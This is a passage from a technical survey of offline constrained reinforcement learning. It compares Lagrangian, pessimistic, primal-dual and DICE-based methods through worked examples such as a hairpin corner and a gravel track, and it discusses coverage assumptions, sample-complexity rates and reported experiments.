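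This comparison changes both the learning method and the use of the game, so the failure may be due to LSPI. In a more informative second experiment, Le and colleagues searched over a grid of weights for the two limits, with both LSPI and FQI. About 10% of all the resulting policies met both limits, all from FQI. If each method produced half of the policies, about 20% of the FQI policies met both limits.

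Even at a 10% success rate, a designer who tries 22 random pairs of weights has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. At 20%, 11 pairs are enough. The game trains two policies per round, so 22 training runs are enough for only 11 rounds. With two limits, the game therefore saves at most a modest amount of computation.

The search gets worse quickly as limits are added. Suppose each limit independently rules out the same share of weights, and two limits leave 10% of the combinations. Five limits would then leave about 0.3%. The game would still train two policies per round but might need more rounds.

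Without a simulator, the designer would also have to use FQE estimates to identify the successful policies, but the game depends on the same estimates.

### The policies inside the racing mixture

Le and colleagues plotted the range of results for the individual policies in the racing mixture and reported that these policies "almost always" met the constraints. The policies also tended to have a lower main cost than the data-collecting policy.

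This is reassuring for anyone who wants to deploy a single policy, because when every policy in a mixture meets the limits, the best one does at least as well as the mixture. The racing mixture was apparently close to this, apart from the policies that braked too much.

It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about cases like the two-driver race, where the solution has to be a mixture. The experiment also does not show that the mixture was optimal, since a solution that could offset one member's excess with another's slack might have been faster.

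### Helpful data and a simulator for checking

Both datasets contain random actions, which FQI and FQE need. If the appendix describes the grid data correctly, the data-collecting policy chose each of the four moves with a probability of at least 0.95/4, or about 24%, on every square. This makes M about 4.2 in the coverage condition of Le and colleagues, close to the best possible value of 4. The policy may rarely visit squares near the goal, but when it does, it chooses each move about equally often.

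The racing data share some of this advantage. With only 12 actions, even occasional random choices soon cover a lot of alternatives. Logs from ordinary drivers would be much less helpful, because people don't brake at random on a straight. The paper proposes using existing driving records, but it tests the method on records from a learner that deliberately explored.

With the simulator, Le and colleagues could run the returned policies and measure their costs directly, so the reported constraint satisfaction doesn't depend on FQE being right. A designer with only the logs would have had to use the FQE estimates and the estimated gap to decide whether the car was safe to drive.

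The definition of the problem also depended on the simulator, because the racing limits came from an agent trained online. The experiment appears to use a single track, so it doesn't show how the policies would drive on others.

### A later test on simulated robots

The algorithm did poorly in a direct comparison two years later. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) tested it on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The robots had to move well while keeping the discounted total of their joint torque below 30, to spare the motors.

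Each dataset had two million transitions, about 21 times as many as the racing data. Half came from a policy trained to stay within the limit and half from a policy that earned more reward but exceeded it. On all three robots, the 2019 method diverged and failed to learn a good policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to large errors in the value estimates for actions that the data don't contain, and note that the method assumes whoever collected the data explored enough.

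That explanation is plausible, because a joint torque can take any value in a range and two trained policies cover only a small part of the possible combinations. Results from two of the other baselines also support it. Both added a Lagrangian multiplier to an offline learner that keeps its policy close to the logged behaviour. They learned unevenly and earned less reward than Xu and colleagues' new method, but only the 2019 method is reported to have diverged.

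However, the test is not a clean replication. Le and colleagues' FQI compares a finite list of actions, so Xu and colleagues had to replace it with a 2008 version for continuous actions. Le and colleagues had already described that version in a footnote as a variant of fitted policy iteration, not the FQI they analyse. The replacement may therefore have caused part of the divergence. Xu and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and they changed the task, the type of action and the data at once. Rerunning the racing task without the random actions in the logs would isolate the effect of coverage much better.

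## Pessimistic methods for actions the data rarely show

Fitted Q iteration picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often the action whose cost it underestimates most. The worst underestimates tend to occur for actions with few records. FQE then estimates the constraint cost of the chosen action from the same few records, and the penalty player uses that estimate to set the multipliers. A single record with unusually low costs can therefore distort both the policy and the multipliers.

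In an example with a single decision at a hairpin, each estimate is the average of the logged outcomes. The constraint caps damage to the car at 4.

| Action | Records | Main cost | True constraint cost | Logged constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 900 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Coast | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Full throttle | 1 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

Full throttle has a 40% chance of causing a crash with damage of 100, but the dataset contains only one attempt, which did not end in a crash. The correct solution is to brake or coast with equal probability, which gives a main cost of 11 and a constraint cost of 4. In the logged data, however, full throttle has the lowest main and constraint costs, so FQI picks it at every multiplier. FQE estimates its constraint cost as 0, well under the limit, so the multiplier falls towards zero. The estimated duality gap closes, and the algorithm returns a policy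 whose true constraint cost is ten times the limit.

With ten records of full throttle, the chance that all ten drivers got through would be 0.6%. But large tasks have many rare actions. If 50 corners each had one record of full throttle, it would look safe at about 30 of them, and FQI would choose it there.

### Judging a policy by its worst plausible cost

Pessimistic methods lower estimates of reward and raise estimates of constraint cost, by a margin that grows as the records become fewer. Le and colleagues' main cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so pessimism raises both of their costs.

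The benefit follows from one line of algebra. Let C⁺(π) be an estimate that is never below the true main cost C(π) and exceeds it by at most w(π), which is small if the data cover π well. If π̂ is the policy with the lowest C⁺, then for any other policy π,

C(π̂) ≤ C⁺(π̂) ≤ C⁺(π) ≤ C(π) + w(π).

The bound doesn't include w(π̂), the margin of π̂. It would if the estimates were ordinary ones that can be wrong in either direction, and w(π̂) can be huge because the search tends to select policies with large errors. A pessimistic learner therefore needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match, while the 2019 theorem requires concentrability for every sequence of policies.

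For problems with finitely many states and no constraints, this idea gives the best possible rate. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) cites a pessimistic method that needs on the order of S · C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) records, ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, and C* measures how much more often state-action pairs occur under an optimal policy than in the data. With S = 100, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, the method needs about 200 million records for an error of 1 in a total discounted reward that can reach 100, and about 2 million for an error of 10.

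### When no policy looks safe enough

The same idea partly works for a constraint limit. Suppose G⁺ never underestimates a policy's constraint cost, and we accept only policies with G⁺(π) ≤ τ. Every accepted policy then meets the limit, however poor the data. But the guarantee on how the chosen policy compares with others becomes weaker, because it covers only policies that pass the same test. A policy is certain to pass only if its true cost is below τ by at least the amount G⁺ might overestimate it. The optimal policy's cost usually equals τ, so the test may reject it.

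Suppose the margin at the hairpin is 60 divided by the square root of the number of records of each action. The pessimistic constraint costs are then 4 for braking, 12 for coasting and 60 for full throttle. Only braking meets the limit of 4, so the main cost is 12 instead of 11. If the limit were 3, no action would meet it, although braking has a true constraint cost of only 2. The designer would need 3,600 records of braking instead of 900 to bring its pessimistic constraint cost down to 3.

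Pessimism about the reward can't make a policy look infeasible, but it can conflict with pessimism about the constraint. Pessimism about the reward favours behaviour that is common in the data. If most logged drivers broke the limit, the constraint estimate correctly rules that behaviour out. Gentler driving that rarely appears in the logs may also be ruled out, because pessimism raises its estimated constraint cost when data are scarce. In a Lagrangian method, every policy then seems to exceed the limit, so the multiplier rises to its cap and the main cost has almost no influence on the learned policy.

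### The Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this conflict by applying pessimism to only one part of the game. Their algorithm, PDCA, maximises a reward r subject to limits on constraint costs. It keeps the policy player and the penalty player and adds a third player, made up of critics that estimate Q functions for the current policy π_k.

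To choose a Q function f from a class F, the reward critic uses two quantities:

E(f) = max over w in W of |average of w(x, a) · (f(x, a) − r − γf(x′, π_k))|

A(f) = average of f(x, π_k) − f(x, a)

The averages are over the records, W is a class of weighting functions, and f(x, π_k) is the average of f over the policy's actions in state x. E(f) is small if f satisfies the Bellman equation on average under every weighting in W. A(f) measures how much π_k seems to improve on the logged actions.

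Each round has four steps:

1. The reward critic picks the f that minimises 2E(f) + A(f). Among functions that fit the data about equally well, this favours those that are least flattering to the new policy.
2. For each constraint cost, a cost critic picks the function g that minimises 2E(g) − A(g), with that cost in place of r. This favours functions that make the new policy look expensive.
3. The penalty player puts the whole cap B on the limit with the largest estimated excess, or sets every multiplier to zero if the policy seems to meet all the limits.
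4. The policy player changes the action probabilities in every state, for example by the rule

π_{k+1}(a | x) ∝ π_k(a | x) · exp(η[f(x, a) − Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(x, a)]).

The output is again a uniform mixture of all the policies. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in front of A in the cost critic. The definition and the practical version have a minus sign, and a plus would make unfamiliar actions look cheap.)

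Step 4 applies exponentiated gradient to the actions, whereas Le and colleagues apply it to the multipliers. PDCA reverses the players' roles from the 2019 game. The policy player moves first and needs the no-regret rule. The penalty player sees the policy before choosing, so it can pick the worst multipliers for that policy.

### What replaces Bellman completeness

FQE needs a Bellman complete class because each target it fits is computed from its previous estimate. PDCA instead searches directly for critics with no average one-step error. The true Q function has none under any weighting, so F only has to contain the Q functions of the candidate policies, a condition called realisability, and need not be complete.

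The two-state example, in which FQE's estimate grew by 8% per round, shows the difference. Both states lead to state 2 at zero cost, and each function in the class assigns value v to state 1 and 2v to state 2. With γ = 0.9, the function's one-step error is −0.8v in state 1 and 0.2v in state 2. The policy visits state 1 5% of the time and state 2 95% of the time. Weighted by these frequencies, the average error is 0.15v, which is zero only for the correct answer, v = 0.

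The result also assumes that, for the reward and cost critics, the class of importance weights W contains the ratio of the optimal policy's visit frequencies to those in the data. This assumption is why the result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound, which assumes only realisability and concentrability.

The practical version weakens this argument. To avoid searching over weights, Hong and colleagues let W contain every function between zero and a constant. With continuous states, each record can then have its own weight, and ordinary randomness no longer averages out. Suppose the next state's value is 0 or 10 with equal probability and discounting is negligible. The true Q value is 5, and the errors of −5 and +5 cancel in the theory. But putting the largest allowed weight on the positive errors and zero on the negative ones gives an average of 2.5 times that weight, so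 the critic treats this randomness as an error in the true function.

### Why the penalty player still needs full coverage

The critics' pessimism is enough to compare the current policy with the optimal one, because that comparison only requires the errors to have a known sign. Setting a multiplier, however, requires knowing whether G(π_k) is above or below the limit, and a deliberately high estimate can get this wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore use a separate estimate without pessimism for the penalty player. This estimate must be accurate for whatever policy comes up in each round, so the data must cover every policy in the class. They suggest that pessimistic constraint estimates and a different rule for the multipliers might remove this requirement, but leave it to future work.

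The separate estimate also brings back some of the completeness problem. The theorem assumes an evaluator whose error shrinks as 1/√n whenever the class contains the policy's Q function and the data cover the policy. Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound that extends to policy evaluation, so no evaluator can do this on every such problem. Hong and colleagues cite Zanette's evaluator, whose error has an extra factor that measures how far one-step updates fall outside the class. PDCA avoids the completeness assumption only if that factor is moderate.

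A stronger assumption about the weights would solve this. Let J(π) be the policy's expected discounted reward, or the constraint cost if that is what we are evaluating, and let x₀ be the starting state. A lemma in the PDCA paper implies that

(1 − γ)(f(x₀, π) − J(π)) = average one-step error of f over π's own visits.

If W contains the right weights for every policy, any function with small E(f) gives a good estimate of J(π), even without completeness. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) list PDCA with this stronger assumption in their comparison, but the PDCA paper requires only the optimal policy's weights.

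PDCA's measure of coverage is also less strict than the largest ratio, because it uses the root mean square of the ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a hairpin that makes up 0.01% of the records. The largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square is only about 1.4, because so few records have the large ratio.

PDCA did better than the 2019 method in small random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, but its results were mixed on harder simulated tasks with ball, car and four-legged robots. On four of those tasks, its constraint cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit, averaged over three limits with three training runs each. PDCA's theorem guarantees much smaller violations, but the networks and weight class in the experiments don't meet its assumptions.

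### Covering one good policy

Ko and colleagues remove the need to evaluate policies that the data don't cover. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, has a fourth player, which assigns each state and action in the logs a weight w(x, a) no greater than a cap C*. The penalty player uses the weighted average of the logged constraint signals instead of a separate estimate of the current policy's constraint value. Another player chooses a Q function to expose any mismatch between the weights and how often the policy actually visits each state and action.

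At the hairpin with a cap of 10, the single record of full throttle can carry at most about 1% of the total weight. A driver who always uses full throttle would need a weight of 1,001 on that record, so the capped weights cannot represent that driver. The correct mixture of braking and coasting needs a weight of only about 5 on the coasting records. However, the designer has to know a suitable cap in advance and cannot tell from the logs how much weight the optimal policy needs.

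The weights create a new difficulty, which Ko and colleagues call spurious saddle points. They construct a problem in which the game has a saddle point with a suboptimal policy, even though the function classes contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal Q function for every set of multipliers. A limited class of Q functions may contain none that shows that this policy is suboptimal. To rule this out, they require the class to contain Q functions for every candidate policy, so PDOCRL needs less data coverage but doesn't relax the requirements on the function class.

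The table compares the guarantees for bringing the main objective and the limits within ε of their targets. It omits constants, logarithms and the sizes of the function classes. The slack φ is the margin by which some policy stays inside every limit, divided by the largest possible discounted total.

| | 2019 method | PDCA | PDOCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function class | Bellman complete | Contains the Q functions of every policy | Contains the reward Q function of every policy and its sums with the constraint Q functions |
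| Policies the data must cover | Every sequence of policies | Every policy in the class | One optimal policy |
| Importance weights | None | Those of an optimal policy | Those of an optimal policy |
| Records | C∞/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε²) | C₂²/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | C*²/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) |
| Basis for the multipliers | FQE | Separate off-policy estimate | Weighted average of logged signals |
| Output | Uniform mixture | Uniform mixture | Uniform mixture |

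C∞ and C* bound the largest ratio, for all policies and for one optimal policy respectively, and C₂ is the root mean square.

The rate for the 2019 method comes from Hong and colleagues. Six of the ten powers of 1/(1 − γ) come from squaring the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ in the cost bound, and the other four come from V̄⁴ in the sample size. Dividing all costs by V̄ before applying the theorem would reduce the ten powers to eight. The 2019 entry leaves out the cap B, while the later rates include its effect through φ. The informal theorem for PDOCRL omits the horizon and the slack, so its entry takes them from the stated bounds on the function classes.

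With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.1 and ε = 1, both newer rates give about 10 billion records before including coverage and logarithmic factors, compared with 10²⁰ for the 2019 method, or 10¹⁶ after rescaling. This is a big theoretical improvement, but 10 billion is still about 100,000 times the size of the racing dataset.

Learning from partial coverage was already possible under stronger structural assumptions. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε² when the problem is linear in known features and the data cover the relevant features. Ko and colleagues list two other methods that work under partial coverage with more general function classes. One needs the data distribution. The other needs either the data distribution or a reference policy, and must solve a min-max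 problem that is intractable in general.

In the experiments, PDOCRL was the only method with an average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. Its average cost was 0.30 times the limit, but its average normalised reward was also 0.30, the lowest of the eight methods. Imitating the logged episodes that met the limit earned an average reward of 0.52 at 0.82 times the limit. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, PDOCRL earned almost no reward. Under its guarantee, PDOCRL should approach the optimal policy with enough data, but these results seem to support only its caution.

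*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) extends constrained offline learning to logged comparisons between pairs of responses. The method maximises one group's expected reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, while keeping another group's expected reward above a minimum. For each multiplier the best policy has a closed form, so only the multiplier needs optimising. However, Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference policy can produce every response, and their guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each one.

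### Assigning high cost to unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu and colleagues tested against the 2019 algorithm on simulated robots, makes its constraint estimate pessimistic by assigning a high constraint cost to actions unlike those in the logs. It also learns reward values only from transitions it classifies as safe.

At the hairpin, CPQ would raise the estimated damage from full throttle well above the limit, despite the one good record. The learner then ignores the action's low main cost. If the cutoff for safe transitions is the limit of 4, CPQ also excludes coasting, which has a constraint cost of 6. That leaves braking, with a main cost of 12, although a mixture of braking and coasting would reach 11.

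This directly addresses the failure at the hairpin, but the resulting number is no longer an estimate of the constraint cost. A value of 60 could mean that an action does severe damage or that nobody has tried it. A designer who wants to know whether the final policy meets its limit still needs a separate evaluation.

CPQ can also mistake a safe action for a dangerous one because the safe action is rare in the data. Gentle braking, for example, may be rare in logs from reckless drivers. Hong and colleagues class CPQ among the practical methods without provable guarantees. In one comparison under a tight limit, CPQ broke the limit on three of eight tasks and earned almost no reward on three others.

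### Keeping the multiplier update without separate evaluation

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents O3SRL, which keeps the game but hands the problem of unfamiliar actions to an existing offline learner. The main experiments use TD3+BC, which combines a standard value-based learner with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. For a multiplier λ, the learner trains on the reward

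r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

where c is the constraint cost of the step and κ is the limit. Subtracting (1 − γ)κ at every step amounts to subtracting κ from the discounted total, so the value of this reward is the Lagrangian.

The tested version of O3SRL chooses among five multipliers between 0 and 5 using EXP3, a no-regret rule for multi-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that option. In each round, O3SRL draws a multiplier, trains the policy with it for ten gradient steps, and uses the estimated value of the combined reward to adjust that multiplier's probability. It therefore never estimates the constraint cost separately.

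According to the paper, Le and colleagues' 2019 method needs two policy-learning runs and four off-policy evaluations per round, and the evaluation errors can grow exponentially over the rounds. The count is right for a single limit, but the racing task has two limits and would need six evaluations. Most of these runs and evaluations are for the duality-gap test, which O3SRL doesn't have. Without that test, each round of Le and colleagues' method would need one learning run and one evaluation per limit, since the multiplier update uses only the constraint estimates.

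The claim about exponential growth conflicts with the 2019 proof, which averages errors over rounds. If every FQE estimate is wrong by at most e, the mixture's estimated Lagrangian is wrong by at most (1 + B)e, regardless of the number of rounds. The convergence proof for O3SRL averages its own learner's errors in the same way. Exponential growth like that in the two-state example happens over the regressions within one run of FQE, not over the rounds of the game.

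### How much evaluation O3SRL really avoids

O3SRL still needs an estimate of the current policy's value on the combined reward, and its second theorem assumes that the offline learner's estimate is correct on average. Computing this estimate is still off-policy evaluation, even if it comes from the learner's own value function. At the hairpin, a learner that relied on the one lucky record would assign a very high value to full throttle, and the bandit could not correct it. A learner pessimistic enough to avoid this error usually gives values that are too low, which also breaks the assumption.

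The proof has another problem even with exact values. EXP3's regret bound requires the opponent to commit before seeing which option the player has drawn, but O3SRL's policy learner trains on the drawn multiplier and so responds to it. The 2019 game avoids this problem because its multipliers are not drawn at random.

In the two-driver race, with exact best responses, the multipliers 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 always give Lagrangians of 0, 0.69, 0.38, 0.06 and −0.25. The penalty player maximises the Lagrangian, so EXP3 comes to favour 1.25. The best response to 1.25 is the slow driver, with a main cost of 1 instead of the optimal 0.75. If the multipliers were 0.9 apart, EXP3 would favour 0.9, and the best response would be the fast driver, whose constraint cost is four times the limit. The bandit fails in both cases because it looks for a single multiplier and, as noted earlier, no single multiplier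 returns the right mixture.

The tested version may avoid this problem because ten gradient steps are too few to reach a full best response. The policy instead trains on something like the average of recent multipliers. The experiments also keep only the last policy, to save memory, while both theorems are about averages over all rounds. We can therefore conclude little from the theorems about the program that produced the results.

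### O3SRL under tight limits

The main experiments used eight simulated tasks in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot runs along a corridor or follows a circle. With a limit of 5 on the total cost of an episode, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on all eight. Among the methods that met the limit on a given task, it had the highest reward on two tasks, the second highest on five and the third highest on the car's corridor task. The paper's text, however, describes it as second on all six tasks where it wasn't first.

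At least one policy violated its constraint even though the average cost was within the limit. For the drone in the corridor, the mean cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Up to rounding, the only three non-negative numbers with that mean and standard deviation are 0, 0 and 2.04, so one of the three policies had about twice the allowed cost. A designer who trains only once could get that policy and, without a simulator, would have no direct way to notice the violation.

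When the cost limit for the drone on the circle task rose from 5 to 40, O3SRL's normalised reward rose from 0.49 to 0.65, and its cost was 0.85 times the new limit. Replacing TD3+BC with another offline learner, implicit Q-learning, gave similar costs and slightly lower rewards on the four circle tasks. O3SRL met a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks and exceeded it by 31% on the other.

On the drone's circle task with a cost limit of 40, one fixed multiplier gave a reward of 0.82 at 1.88 times the limit, and the next larger one gave 0.52 at 0.08 times the limit. O3SRL, which chooses its multiplier adaptively, gave a reward of 0.65 at 0.85 times the limit. Choosing randomly between the two fixed-multiplier policies, with the first used 43% of the time, would give about the same reward and cost. O3SRL does this with a single policy, so the user doesn't have to randomize between one whose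 cost is nearly twice the limit and one whose cost is far below it.

The choice of multipliers still mattered. At the same limit, five evenly spaced values gave a reward of only 0.45, compared with the 0.65 from placing more of them at the low end. This comparison relied on running the policies in the simulator. Someone with only logged data would have to choose the spacing and the cap on the multipliers without it.

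## Methods that reweight the data distribution

Most of the methods described so far learn a policy and use a separate value estimate to assess its constraint cost. Another family of methods first chooses how often each state-action pair should occur, then derives a policy from these frequencies. These methods estimate the constraint cost as a weighted average of the logged costs.

### Choosing frequencies instead of a policy

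An occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ adds up to 1 over all states and actions. If d(x, a) is this scaled version, the constrained problem becomes

minimise Σ d(x, a) c(x, a)

subject to Σ d(x, a) gᵢ(x, a) ≤ (1 − γ)τᵢ for every limit i,

Σ_a d(x′, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(x′) + γ Σ d(x, a) P(x′ | x, a) for every state x′,

and d(x, a) ≥ 0,

where p₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states and P those of the transitions. The equations for each state x′ are the flow conditions, which balance visits against starts and arrivals as before and so ensure that some policy really has the occupancy d. Everything is linear in d, so this is a linear programme.

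The learner doesn't know P and has no records of the new policy's visits. Methods based on distribution correction estimation (DICE) therefore use the ratio

w(x, a) = d(x, a) / μ(x, a),

where μ is the frequency in the data. The average main cost per step is then the average of w · c over the records, and the average constraint cost is the average of w · g. All costs share the same weights. Unlike the importance weights of whole episodes, w is not a product over many steps. *Trajectory density ratios* of this stationary kind do not grow with the horizon if the process mixes quickly, according to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), but they still have to be finite.

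For example, suppose a track has two states, road and gravel, and the discount factor is 0.5. Every race starts on the road. There, the driver can stay on the road at a main cost of 1, or cut the corner at no cost and spend the next step on the gravel. A step on the gravel has a constraint cost of 1 and no main cost, and the car then returns to the road. The driver in the logged data cuts the corner half the time, and the limit on the average constraint cost per step is 0.25.

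| State and action | Share of data | w if the driver always cuts | w of the best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, stay | 0.4 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Road, cut | 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Gravel | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

A driver who always cuts has an average constraint cost of 0.2 × 1.67 = 0.33, which is over the limit. The best policy has a constraint cost of 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 and a main cost of 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Its occupancy is 0.25 for staying and 0.5 for cutting, so it cuts with probability 2/3 when on the road.

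### The penalty and the closed form in COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty to the linear programme to keep w near 1, and thus the policy near the data. The penalty is α times the average of f(w) over the records. The paper uses f(w) = ½(w − 1)² for its small test problems.

In the hairpin example, which has one lucky record of full throttle, always using full throttle requires a weight of 1,001 on that record. The penalty for this is 500α, compared with about 0.9α for the correct mixture of braking and coasting. With α = 0.1, the solution uses full throttle 4.8% of the time and its true constraint cost is 5.9, far below the unpenalised solution's 40 but still over the limit of 4. With α = 1, it uses full throttle 0.5% of the time, its constraint cost is 3.3, and its main cost is 11.4, compared with the optimal 11. The logs alone are not enough to determine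 how large α must be.

To solve the penalised problem, Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier λ to the limit and a multiplier v(x) to the flow condition of each state. For given multipliers, the best weights have a closed form. With the penalty above, it is

w(x, a) = max(0, 1 + e(x, a)/α),

where e(x, a) = −c(x, a) − λg(x, a) + γE[v(x′)] − v(x).

The advantage e(x, a) measures how much better action a is than v(x) predicts. Actions with a positive advantage get more weight than they have in the data, and sufficiently bad actions get none.

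On the gravel track with α = 1, the solution is λ = 1.125, v(road) = −1.25 and v(gravel) = −2. The advantage is −0.375 for staying on the road, 0.25 for cutting and 0.25 for being on the gravel. These advantages give exactly the weights in the last column of the table.

Substituting the closed form leaves one function to minimise over v and λ ≥ 0:

average of [w e − αf(w)] + (1 − γ)E[v(x₀)] + λ(1 − γ)τ

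This function is convex in v and λ, so a single minimisation replaces the repeated FQI and FQE runs of the 2019 game and determines the policy's occupancy and the multiplier together.

### Why one policy is enough

In the two-driver race, no multiplier identified the right mixture. The same problem arises on the gravel track without a penalty, where every policy ties at λ = 3. The penalty removes the tie because f is strictly convex, so each λ has only one best w. The solution at λ = 1.125 has the same occupancy as a mixture that always cuts in 75% of races and never cuts in the rest. As shown earlier, every mixture has a stationary randomised policy with the same occupancy, so the user needs only one policy.

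The penalty has a drawback when α is large. With α = 2.4, the solution on the gravel track stays below the constraint limit, with a constraint cost of 0.23 and a main cost of 0.3.

### Raising the constraint estimate

The simplest version of COptiDICE compares the weighted average of g directly with the limit, and it often exceeded the limit in the simulated control tasks. Lee and colleagues explain that errors in the reward estimate may do little harm if the actions are still ranked correctly, but the constraint depends on the estimated value itself.

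The final version therefore uses an upper bound. For the current w, it finds the distribution over records that maximises the weighted constraint cost, subject to the flow conditions and a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the logs of at most ε. This search reduces to another minimisation, which takes much less computation than the bootstrap.

The method adapts the earlier CoinDICE, which re-estimates w for each candidate distribution and gives valid confidence bounds in large samples. COptiDICE keeps w fixed to save computation and lets the user choose ε, so its safety margin has no stated confidence level. The margin also can't include outcomes that are missing from the logs. At the hairpin, reweighting the one record of full throttle can't produce a crash, so only the penalty α protects against one.

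Adding the upper bound replaces the single minimisation with an algorithm that alternates between improving v, the upper bound and λ, and trains a policy alongside them. Neural networks also make the problem non-convex.

Random transitions cause a further bias, because the practical algorithm computes w from one logged next state instead of an average. Suppose α = 1 and the advantage computed from a record is 2 or −2 with equal probability, depending on where the car ends up. The true advantage is 0, so w should be 1, but the records give weights of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The bias disappears when transitions are deterministic. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets* (2026) trains a separate network to predict the advantage before computing w, which averages out this noise, but its algorithm has no cost limit.

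### What extraction loses

The weights do not determine the car's action in states missing from the logs. In a small problem, normalising μ(x, a)w(x, a) within each state gives the policy. For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues train a network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each record by w.

The network may not be able to represent the solution. If half the good records show a path to the left of an obstacle and half show a path to the right, a network that outputs a single bell curve will centre it on the obstacle. Lee and colleagues use a mixture of five bell curves, which reduces this problem.

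Some states may also have zero weight on every action. The solution never visits these states, so it doesn't specify what to do there, but a deployed car could still reach one after an estimation error. The estimated constraint cost is calculated from the weights, so it doesn't account for any change that the network introduces.

When the dataset doesn't cover every state and action, COptiDICE solves a reduced problem that includes only the logged ones. This restriction is sensible, but if the logs contain only one action per state, COptiDICE cannot improve on the logged behavior. The extracted network can still pick actions between or beyond the logged ones.

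### The COptiDICE experiments

Lee and colleagues first generated 10,000 random problems with 50 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. The limit on the average constraint cost was 0.1, and the logged policy had a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11. The datasets contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes.

When the logged policy met the limit, solving a model estimated from the data led to severe violations on the smallest datasets. Methods that stayed closer to the data did better, and COptiDICE with the upper bound had the fewest violations. When the logged policy broke the limit, all the baselines violated it severely, and only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met it, though the bound reduced its reward on very small datasets.

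These problems suit a method that stays near the data, because the policy that generated the data already achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in reward over random behaviour, and its constraint cost was within 10% of the limit. The experiments also leave out the 2019 Lagrangian game. Lee and colleagues object that it handles only discrete actions and repeatedly solves a full decision problem, but neither limitation prevents a comparison on problems with four actions and 50 states.

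The experiments also included four simulated control tasks: a cart with a pole, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The constraint cost was 1 for each step that broke a safety rule. The limit was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.3 for the others, so the policy could break the rule in 10% or 30% of steps. The datasets had 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, of which 80% met the limit. Over five training runs per task, the upper-bound version met the limit more reliably than the other methods and earned much more reward than plain imitation.

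On the walker, Lee and colleagues also reduced the share of safe episodes to 50% and 20%. Rewards and costs rose for every method. The version with the upper bound was more robust than the version without it, which had severe violations when most episodes were unsafe, because the penalty then pulled the policy towards unsafe behaviour.

### How semi-gradient training breaks the estimate

COptiDICE builds on OptiDICE, an unconstrained method that does poorly on larger tasks. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 49 for OptiDICE and 75 for a variant called SemiDICE on nine simulated-robot datasets.

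The variant trains v differently. Each record involves the value of v at both the current state and the next state. Full-gradient training adjusts both values, and the two adjustments can conflict. Semi-gradient training adjusts only the current state's value and treats the next state's value as a fixed target, much as FQI does.

This makes training more stable, but it breaks the flow conditions, because adjusting the next state's value is what accounts for arrivals. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting weights satisfy a different condition in each state:

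Σ_a π_b(a | x) w(x, a) = 1,

where π_b is the logged policy. The weights are now ratios of action probabilities, π(a | x)/π_b(a | x), which Kim and colleagues call a policy correction. They account for the new policy's actions but not for the different states it reaches.

On the gravel track, the policy correction for a driver who always cuts corners is 0 for staying, 2 for cutting and 1 for the gravel, where there is only one action. The estimated constraint cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, but the true value is 0.33. The estimate is 0.2 for every policy, so the limit of 0.25 always appears to be met. The multiplier therefore falls to zero, and the learner cuts every corner.

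The rewards can still be good because extraction only compares actions within the same state, so multiplying all the weights in a state by the same number doesn't change the policy. SemiDICE also never gives zero weight to every action in a state, so it avoids OptiDICE's undefined actions. A designer who looked only at reward would see an improvement and no sign that the constraint estimate had failed.

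### Restoring the flow conditions

Kim and colleagues fix this by keeping the policy correction and adding the missing factor, w(x), which is each state's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the data. For a given policy, the flow conditions determine w(x) uniquely. Kim and colleagues find it with another convex minimisation and use an extra network to reduce the bias from single samples. On the gravel track, w(x) is 0.83 for the road and 1.67 for the gravel. Multiplying by the policy correction gives 1.67 for both cutting and the gravel, and the constraint estimate becomes the correct 0.33.

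They tested this on SemiDICE policies for three simulated robots. The table shows the root mean square error in the estimated discounted return.

| Estimator | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the state factor | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

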